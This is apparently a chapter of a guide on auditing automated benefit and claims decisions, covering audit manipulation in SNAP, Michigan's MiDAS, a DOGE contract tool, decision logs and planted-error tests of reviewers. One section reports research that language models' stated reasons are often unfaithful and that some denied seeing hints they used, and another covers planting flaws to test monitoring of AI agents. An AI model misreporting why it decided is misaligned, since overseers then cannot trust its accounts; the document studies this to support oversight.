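Virginia paid $7.15 million in 2017 to settle claims about how it audited a sample of its finished decisions. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the state admits that a consultant trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers objected that this was dishonest, and a manager pressured and intimidated them into doing it.

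Dropping a few cases from a sample can greatly lower the reported error rate. If the benefits office's auditors dropped 6 of the 12 wrong refusals from their sample of 300, they would report 6 errors in 294 cases. The reported rate would fall from 4.0% to 2.0%, although 98% of the sample would remain. An audit report should therefore state how many cases the auditors dropped and why, and what the rate would be if all of those cases were errors.

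Wisconsin settled for almost $7 million in the same year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* reports that the agency admitted, among other practices, asking households leading questions and giving extra scrutiny only to cases with errors, in the hope of overturning the error findings. An honest office can make the second mistake by rechecking only its auditors' disagreements, as in the example above.

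Wisconsin also left verifying information out of the documents it gave USDA. Federal reviewers start from the state's records, so a state can weaken the recheck by controlling what they see. In Virginia, the biased reviews continued from 2010 to 2015.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million* reports that by 2021 the government had recovered more than $60 million from Osnes, her firm and seven states. Florida's settlement involved no finding of liability. The investigation grew out of a nationwide audit by USDA's inspector general, and employees in several states had raised concerns.

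USDA also limits how closely a state's reviewers can work with the staff who set its SNAP policy. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* objects that this stops states from responding quickly to the causes of errors. Both positions are reasonable, so the benefits office could keep its auditors separate until they have settled a month's results, then have them explain the errors to the people who run the system.

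### Michigan's late audit

Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud before it found out how often its software, MiDAS, was wrong. MiDAS began issuing fraud findings in October 2013. Bridge Michigan reports that the software's design allowed it to operate without human oversight. In August 2015, the agency stopped using MiDAS to issue these findings and assigned trained staff to investigate every case.

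The agency finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

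Investigators may have prevented some errors, but the agency didn't refer cases to them at random, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their work. The agency later reversed nearly half of the findings even in the cases it had referred.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The definition of an error therefore mattered, because auditors who checked only for an overpayment would have passed most of these cases. In other reversed cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. Robodebt had a similar fault.

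Earlier reviews had produced very different figures. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked so far were wrong. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Each figure covered only the cases the agency had reached, so neither was a good estimate for all of them. A random sample would have given a usable estimate at the start.

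The audit could also have been tiny. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would typically have contained 17 errors. From that result, the agency could have concluded that at least 60% of the findings were wrong, which is more than enough reason to stop. Instead, the computer went on to make about 1,500 wrong findings a month. Appeals could not make up for the missing audit, because they resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

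The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The money came up to four years late, and a refund doesn't undo the harm to people who had to manage without it. A state fund that included fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### How often to audit

There is no agreed schedule for checking a system that is already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists as open questions how often to monitor a system and how monitoring differs from an audit. The report focuses on generative AI and describes problems without recommending a sample size or a timetable.

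A sample can reduce some of those problems. Workshop participants said they lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, and deciding a small number of cases again provides some. The report also warns that human monitoring may not keep up as systems grow. But the size of an audit depends mainly on the precision an office wants, so a system that makes ten times as many decisions doesn't need ten times as many auditors.

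One participant said people in the field ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. SNAP does calculate this uncertainty, but USDA publishes it years after the rates. In August 2026, the latest available standard errors were for 2023.

Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The SNAP settlements are a clear example. An office can reduce the risk by barring the people being audited from choosing cases, dropping them or deciding which to recheck.

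The history of MiDAS suggests auditing a new system in its first weeks, before it has made thousands of decisions. After that, the benefits office could draw a small sample every month, as the states do for SNAP, and an extra one whenever it changes the software, the rules or the source of its data.

The office should also decide in advance what audit result would make it act. Rao and colleagues report that participants were unsure what should happen after monitoring detects a problem. The EDPS recommends that the people supervising a system have the power to halt it entirely if they suspect a general fault. The office might, for example, stop issuing automatic refusals if auditors find 24 or more errors in a sample of 300.

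### How many people an audit helps

An audit is a poor way to correct individual decisions. In the worked example, the auditors find 12 of the 120 people wrongly refused that month. The office can pay those 12, but only after they have gone without the money for a time, and the other 108 remain unpaid. Reading 300 more refusals would help about 12 more people.

The office can help many more people if several errors have the same cause. Suppose that in 5 of the 12 cases, the system used a payroll record older than the claim. The office can then search all 3,000 refusals for payroll records like this and decide those cases again. If the sample is typical, the office will find about 50 people whom the system wrongly refused for this reason. It can also repeat the search for earlier months and change the software so that the error doesn't recur. The office can only run these searches if it has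 kept a record of the data behind each decision.

An audit is more likely to reveal a shared cause of errors if that cause is common. Each refusal has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. If a fault affects 30 refusals a month, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it affects only three, the chance is 27%. Auditors may need to see a fault several times before they recognise it as a pattern, so they should keep the errors from each month and look at them together. The office will often learn more about rare faults among refusals from appeals and complaints.

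## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

To find refusals based on an out-of-date payroll record, the benefits office needs each record as it stood on the day of the decision. If an employer reports a leaving date a week after the refusal, anyone who later opens the live record will see that date and may wrongly conclude that the system ignored it.

The decision log should therefore hold copies of what the system received, not links. Suppose the office's system uses a language model to read the documents and apply the income rule. The entry for the claimant whose payroll record came from an old job might look like this:

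| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | What did the system have to work from? | Full text of the claim form and payroll record: 6,240 characters, nothing cut |
| Model and prompt version | Which system made the decision? | Model version 3.2, through the supplier's own service; prompt 14 |
| Settings | Which options were in force? | Temperature 0; input limit of 30,000 characters |
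| Raw output | What exactly did it produce? | 23 March, 10:02. "Refuse. Income of £1,400, payroll record for February." Confidence 94% |
| Routing result | Why did a person see this case? | Held for a reviewer because it is a refusal |
| Shown and opened | What could the reviewer see, and what did they look at? | Shown: rule, missing items, both documents. Opened: both documents. Machine's decision appeared at 14:16 on 24 March |
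| Time spent | Was there time to read the file? | 14:03 to 14:18 |
| First answer and reason | What did the reviewer think before seeing the machine's decision? | 14:15. "Can't tell. Last pay is February. Grant if the employer confirms that the job ended on 2 March." |
| Verdict | Who decided, and what? | Reviewer 12 held the refusal and asked for a call to the employer |
| Later changes | Did the decision stand? | 26 March. Employer confirmed the date. Claim granted, refusal never sent |

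The version field should contain the model version that replied. Many suppliers offer a name such as "latest", which points to a different model after each update. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered in its main runs. It could narrow down the version because a separate test on the same day did log it. An office answering a complaint a year later would have no such test to consult.

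The office also needs a log of changes to the system itself that records, for example, who rewrote the prompt, why, and who approved the change. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping approvals and exceptions in the same record as technical changes, so that an investigator doesn't have to piece them together from emails. They built a small program to show that this is practical, but they illustrate its benefits only with invented scenarios.

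### The tool that read the first 2,500 words

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. It sent each contract to a language model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract's value, and the second decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

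The newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and found that, on both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The first few pages of these contracts contain little more than a summary. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, the model returned "not found" in every field. It then labelled the contract "munchable" on the assumption that it covered administrative support.

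The exact-input field would have exposed the truncation, because every contract longer than 10,000 characters would have shown an input of exactly that length. If the log held only a link to the full contract, a reviewer would naturally assume that the model had read all of it.

Other fields in the model's output, such as contract value, would also have helped. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values add up to about $37 billion. Anyone who sorted the raw outputs by value would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected such errors.

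One list in the prompt started at number 2. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough, but could only guess why the first item was missing. A log of prompt changes would have shown the reason.

The final decisions are harder to trace. Lavingia said the VA cancelled nothing "without human review", and the VA described several layers of review by its staff. But VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The number of cancellations is also in dispute. Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655, while lists from the VA had dozens fewer, according to ProPublica. The VA may have better records than it has released. ProPublica found that at least two dozen flagged contracts were cancelled, but without a verdict and reasons for each, outsiders can't tell how much the tool's label influenced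 the people who cancelled them.

### Why running the system again isn't enough

An office can reconstruct an old decision by sending the same input again if the software applies fixed rules and the office has kept the old version. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it should always choose the most probable next word. The service's computers handle requests in batches, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size or the type of chip can change the response. A tiny rounding difference early in the model's reasoning can alter everything after it.

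Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a specific model accessed through a specific service. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met specified requirements. Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times on each of two days, with the most repeatable settings it allowed. No deployment reproduced all its answers exactly, and 12 changed at least one label, for example from "satisfied" to "not satisfied".

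The models changed the passages they cited more often than their labels. Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests within a day, but cited different passages on 23. Results also varied by service. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 requests through one service and on only one through another, so the example entry names the service. Suzuki always got identical answers from a model run on one machine with a fixed configuration, so an office that controls its own hardware has more options.

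Models can be more consistent when the choice is simpler. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five hosted models, built to pick between options, received the same 50 sets of questions twice. Four made the same choices both times, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. The probabilities the models gave still changed slightly, so a borderline case could go to a reviewer on one run and not on the next. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), one model repeated its decision on all 50 compliance cases, but two others repeated theirs on only 43 and 41.

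In Suzuki's test, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same request gave different labels about 8% of the time. If the benefits office's system were that variable, rerunning the month's 3,000 refusals would change about 240 of them, twice the number that are wrong. Benefit decisions may well be more stable, since the rule is clearer. But a rerun can't prove that the original refusal was a mistake, or which evidence it relied on, even if the result is the same.

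The office therefore has to store the output when the system produces it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about software development. It argues that an organisation needs to know what a result was based on and why it accepted the result, but doesn't need the model to produce the same result again.

The steps that follow a model's answer can be fully repeatable. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, describes a fixed rule that compares the answer with one or two others, obtained with a different prompt or from a different model, and accepts it only if they all agree. Anyone can reapply the rule to the stored answers and get the same result, but that result can still be wrong. In Chejarla's tests, the rule automatically accepted 70% of answers, including 16% of the wrong ones.

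### The model's own reasons

A reviewer can check the reason the model gave in the example entry, but that reason is not a reliable record of what caused the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that influenced the decision and correctly describes how. Language models' explanations often don't meet this definition.

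Researchers can measure this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C, and looking at cases where the hint changes the model's answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason before answering mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some models denied seeing a hint they had used.

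*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model might need to write out its reasoning to work through a year of irregular earnings, but it could probably compare one income figure with a limit without writing anything down.

In the benefits office, a hostile note from a previous caseworker could push the model towards refusing a claim, while its written reason mentioned only income. If the log holds the exact input, auditors can test for this. They could run the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, then compare how often the model refuses. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because the answer might differ between runs even when the input is the same.

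The log should label the model's explanation "reason given by the model", so that nobody later mistakes it for an established cause of the decision. A reviewer's reasons can be rationalisations too, but an investigator can at least interview the reviewer.

### Approvals that look like reviews

Suppose two reviewers uphold a refusal and both write "income over limit", but only one of them read the file. If the log records only the verdict and the reason, their entries will be identical.

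Records of the time spent and the documents opened are much stronger evidence that a reviewer did not read a file than that one did. An approval after four seconds, with no document opened, is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a reviewer who spent fifteen minutes with both documents open may have been on the telephone. Hospital records of double-checked medicines have the same limitation. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the office has to test them on cases it knows to be wrong.

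Timing records can also do harm. A manager who sees that one reviewer takes 15 minutes a case and another takes five may praise the faster one, which would recreate the incentive Robodebt's staff had to approve decisions. The office should tell reviewers what it records and restrict who can see individual times.

None of this helps if nobody reads the log. Software could check it every day for the kinds of fault that went unnoticed in the VA's tool:

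- inputs that stop exactly at the length limit
- the same extracted figure in many unrelated cases
- decisions issued when a required fact was "not found"
- a model or prompt version that nobody approved

A named person should then look at the results. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording who looks at evidence exported from the log. An office that recorded all access to its log could also see when nobody had opened the log for six months.

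### Making changes to the log detectable

An organisation under investigation may be tempted to alter its records. A *hash chain* makes this easier to detect. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a piece of text. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same one. The version that Ojewale and colleagues built works like this:

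1. The software writes a log entry and adds the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value instead.
2. It calculates a hash of the entry and the previous hash together, using a standard method called SHA-256, and stores the result.
3. The next entry includes that result, which links the two.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash in order. The first mismatch shows where someone has altered or removed an entry.

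If someone edits entry 4,000 of the month's 10,000, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 4,001, so the person has to recalculate every later hash as well. A computer can do this in less than a second, so the hash chain offers little protection against an administrator who can rewrite the whole log.

The remedy is to send the latest hash each day to somebody outside the office's control, such as an external auditor or a timestamping service. If someone rewrites the log, it won't match the outside copy of the hash. Comparing the two also reveals whether someone has deleted the newest entries, which the chain alone can't show because the remaining links are intact.

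A chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal a decision that was never logged. The office can look for missing entries by comparing the number of entries in the log with the number of decision letters it sent.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Keeping copies of every claim form and payroll record creates a large store of sensitive information. Data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

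The office could hold less by logging only hashes of the documents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default logs only hashes of the text it exchanges with a model. A hash can confirm that a document somebody still has is the one the system received. But if the payroll record has since changed and nobody kept a copy, nobody can recover the £1,400 figure from the hash. The office also could no longer search its refusals for old payroll records.

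It would be better to keep only versions, times, verdicts and hashes in the chained log, and to put the documents and any written reasons that contain personal details in a second store with tighter access. The office can then delete documents on schedule without breaking the chain. Someone could still work out a short item, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible date until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and delete that value along with the document.

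The documents should be kept at least until the time for appeals has passed and auditors have finished looking for shared causes, which can take years. Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its software's fraud findings almost four years after the software made the first one. If the agency had deleted each record after six months, it would have lost the earliest ones more than a year before it stopped using the software to make these findings.

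### Record-keeping duties in the EU and the UK

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching duty for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both periods. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an office whose supplier holds the logs should secure access to them in its contract.

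*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system operates. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a benefits or recruitment system has to work out what to record.

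*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, to comply with Article 12, logs should show when people exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision, as well as inputs, outputs and versions. This is sensible design, but Article 12 may not require it. The article mentions the people who check results only in its biometric rule, which could mean that legislators chose not to require such records elsewhere.

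In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For those products, the Commission may also limit parts of Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office in an EU country that started using its system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore wait until 2030, although claimants will need the records for appeals long before then.

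In the UK, the ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including what they considered before deciding, and to log every override with the reasons for it. An office that logged only overrides would have no record of the reasons for its approvals, which are most of its decisions.

The same guidance calls for a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if a reviewer proves unreliable. If the log showed that reviewer 12 had approved hundreds of refusals, each within seconds, the office could find those cases and have someone else decide them, provided it still had the files.

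## Testing whether reviewers are reviewing

When 2% of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer and one who changes 2% at random have the same override rate. The rate becomes more useful next to an error rate from an audit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, recommends comparing the two, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing. The comparison puts a limit on the catch rate:

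catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

If audits find that 4% of refusals are wrong and a reviewer overturns 1% of all refusals, the reviewer catches at most a quarter of the errors. A short run without overrides is much weaker evidence of poor review, because at that error rate a batch of 20 refusals has a 44% chance of containing no errors. For a batch of 100, the chance is less than 2%. A high override rate doesn't mean that a reviewer is catching errors, as the experiment with hiring and banking professionals showed.

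Since at least 2019, the UK regulator has asked for more than agreement figures. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), the regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show they had assessed its outputs.

### Signs that someone read the file

The decision log can supply several better indicators, but reviewers or their managers can game all of them.

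| Indicator | What it can reveal | How people can game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case, against the length of the file | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leaving a file open while doing something else | Compare it with the documents opened |
| Evidence opened | Decisions made without the document that settles the case | Clicking through every document | Ask which document settled the case |
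| Agreement with blind re-decisions | Errors that the reviewer accepted | Agreeing answers with the colleague who rechecks | Choose the colleague at random and hide both names |
| Decline over a shift | Tiredness or habit | Saving the easy files for the end of the day | Let software set the order |
| Reversals on appeal | Wrong refusals that the reviewer upheld | Making it harder to appeal | Track how many people appeal as well as how many win |

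The claim form and payroll record in the example log entry come to about 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who approves the refusal after 40 seconds may have known where to look, but can't have read most of the file.

Averages can hide rubber-stamping. In the recruitment tools that the ICO examined, managers weighed up the successful candidates but rubber-stamped the low-scoring ones. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 strong candidates and five seconds on each of 180 weak ones. The average is just over a minute, which could suggest that every candidate got a quick but real review. An office should therefore calculate each indicator separately for refusals and approvals, and use the median as well as the mean.

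The documents a reviewer opens limit what they can find. In a trial in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written summaries of company accounts. Some of the summaries contained one planted wrong figure. When the model could look up only one line of the accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine look-ups, it caught all of them. The trial didn't test people, who would probably catch fewer errors with the same evidence because they can open a document without taking it in.

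The reviewer's choice of evidence also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed faults that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. In the benefits office, opening the payroll record would be a generic check, but comparing its date with the leaving date on the claim form could show that the refusal was wrong.

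When a colleague makes a new, blind decision on some of the reviewer's cases, the office should look at the cases where the colleague disagreed with the machine and count how many the reviewer had also questioned. It shouldn't rely on the overall rate of agreement between the colleague and the reviewer, since two people who approve everything agree 100% of the time.

Two careful people often disagree, though. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians each rated the same 50 decisions by a clinical AI. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Benefit rules are usually more definite than clinical judgement, but an office should still settle disputed cases before holding them against a reviewer.

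The office can measure decline over a shift by comparing reviewers' performance in the first and last hours of the day. A fall in the catch rate is a stronger sign of decline than a fall in time per case, because reviewers may speed up as they become familiar with the work.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At the US health insurer Cigna, the time spent per case revealed much about how doctors reviewed claims, but some points remain in dispute. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

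According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At the benefits office's 15 minutes a case, they would have taken 75,000 hours.

The number of cases would have been a warning even without timing data. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna had these counts, because it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

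Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say Cigna's doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement of 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way of paying doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna said there were about 50 of these procedures and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors review those whose codes don't match.

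The 94% doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about the other claims. The reply gives no alternative figure for how long doctors spent on them. Cigna fairly points out that checking whether two codes match takes very little time. But if the doctors did only that, their signatures added nothing to the software's decision, and many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

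Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue but dismissed the claims over denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

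By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The existing timetable sets the trial for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has reached a judgment, so the 1.2-second figure is strong evidence of how the doctors worked, but not a finding that Cigna broke the law.

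### Why appeals miss most errors

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of the 120 people whom the benefits office wrongly refused appealed, and 80% of those appeals succeeded, they would reveal about 5 of the month's 200 wrong decisions. They would reveal no wrong approvals, because people who are approved don't appeal.

The share of appeals that succeed can also mislead in the other direction. In a letter to Cigna, a member of Congress cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denials in Medicare Advantage, a type of private health plan for older Americans. The letter suggested that if Cigna's figures were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered, ProPublica reported. A rate that high is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal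 and 40 of them win. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 40 to 990, because nobody has checked the other 950.

Some wrong decisions also survive an appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Until then, anyone measuring errors by successful appeals would have counted the denial as correct.

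As a broader measure, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people discover each defect during review, after review but before release, or after release. The benefits office could similarly combine appeals, complaints and audit findings to calculate what share of known errors had already passed a reviewer. That share will rise if the office looks harder for errors, even if the reviewers' work hasn't changed.

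### Planting errors in the queue

A *planted error* is a case that the office knows to be wrong and puts in the queue to measure the catch rate. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was a one-off example. A checklist from the EDPS recommends planting such cases regularly, where this won't affect anyone's rights or make the reviewers worse at their jobs, and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. An office could do it like this:

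1. Take wrong decisions from past audits and appeals, and change the names, dates and amounts.
2. Have two people who know the answer confirm that the file proves the decision wrong.
3. Mix the cases into the queue at a set rate and in random positions.
4. Withdraw each case once the reviewer has answered, so that it never takes effect.
5. Calculate the share caught.
6. Tell the reviewer that the case was a test and, if they missed the error, show them the evidence.

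A good planted error is hard to notice but easy to confirm. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The first errors were too basic to make a useful test. Better ones came from deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The benefits office could likewise remove the only payslip for the relevant month from a file, so that the right answer becomes "can't tell from this file".

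The second step prevents arguments afterwards. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or rejected an AI agent's commands. They missed a third of the planted threats over 40,000 plays, but some of the threats were disputable. One command read a settings file where many programmers keep passwords, and the players couldn't see whether their user did.

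The office can stop a planted case from taking effect by using invented claimants with reference numbers that its payment and letter systems reject. It should check every day that it has withdrawn as many cases as it planted. Some reviewers will want to call the employer, so the phone number in the file has to reach a colleague who knows the invented details.

Forty planted errors would make up 2% of the 2,000 refusals that the benefits office can read in a month, and would take ten hours to review. They would take the place of 40 real refusals, of which one or two would be wrong. The share of wrong decisions in the queue would rise from 4% to about 6%, which is still low, so any gain in alertness would probably come more from the feedback than from the extra errors.

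Planted errors can't measure false alarms, as the peer review researchers acknowledge. A reviewer who called every refusal wrong would catch all 40 planted errors. The office should also plant some refusals that an audit has confirmed as correct, and count how many of them reviewers change. This matters more once reviewers start getting feedback, which may make them quicker to call refusals wrong.

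### Reading the score

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 75%. With so few cases, the simple margin of error is slightly off, and the Wilson interval is a better choice. For a share *p* of *n* cases, it runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* at 0.75 and *n* at 40, the interval is roughly 60% to 86%. If the reviewers caught 24 the next month, the drop could easily be chance. They would have to fall to about 21 before the office could be reasonably confident that something had changed.

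The score is even less precise for individuals. If 12 reviewers share the queue, each sees three or four planted errors a month, so it takes a year to collect 40 per person. If an office ranked its staff on one month's results, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

As in an audit, dividing the number of real errors the reviewers correct by their catch rate estimates the total number of errors. If they correctly change 60 real refusals, there were about 80 wrong ones, and about 20 of them went out. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, the total could be from 70 to 100. This only works if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

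If the benefits office plants cases only in the reviewers' queue, it won't learn whether routing sends them the right files. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across everything that a company's AI agents do, and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor people find. Less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review, so the reviewers' catch rate would cover only a tiny part of the process. The office could plant whole claims at the start of the process, before routing. If routing sent 60% of the resulting errors to reviewers and they caught 75% of those, the process as a whole would catch 45%.

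### Threat images at airports

Airports routinely use planted errors. Security officers look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of baggage but almost never see a real one. *Threat image projection* adds a stored image of a threat to the X-ray of a passenger's actual bag. After the officer responds, the system shows whether it had added a threat. The EDPS suggests this method as a model for keeping reviewers of automated decisions attentive.

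Officers usually find about 80% to 90% of the projected threats. In the EU, many airports must give extra training to anyone who scores below a minimum, and that person has to pass an image test before returning to the job.

The planted images are not always convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 of them. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly placed, for example passing through the heel of a shoe, or because they thought no terrorist would have left it there. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag.

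Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well officers detect real threats. A rough calculation suggests that the unrealistic images didn't raise the airport's overall rate of 88% by much. If officers had caught all of these images, which made up 34% of the total, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. But even the realistic-looking images may be easier to spot than a carefully hidden bomb.

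The scores are more reliable for comparing officers, because those who find more projected threats also do better in a certification test. The evidence that projection makes officers better at finding real threats is weaker. Projection should help by giving them feedback and more frequent targets, but real threats are too rare for an airport to measure the result. A benefits office, by contrast, makes enough real errors to check its catch rate for planted errors against an audit.

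### Objections to planted errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, as some airport officers do. Invented claimants might all have similar names, or documents that are a little too neat. The office can test for this by showing reviewers a mixture of old planted and real cases and asking them to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the office should make the planted cases more realistic. The office should also retire each planted case after a few uses, because reviewers talk to each other about the cases they see.

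Planted errors also resemble only the failures that somebody already knows about. Robodebt's managers are unlikely to have planted a debt based on averaged income, since they treated averaging as correct. Staff could have caught 100% of planted typing errors while they sent out thousands of false debts. Random audits only partly solve this problem. They can reveal new kinds of error, which the office can then plant, but until then the catch rate covers only known kinds.

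Secret tests can damage trust, especially if managers use them to catch people out. The ICO's "mystery shopping" option goes further than planting a wrong decision by giving reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This might show whether they stick to a sound judgement, but it could also teach them that disagreeing leads to trouble.

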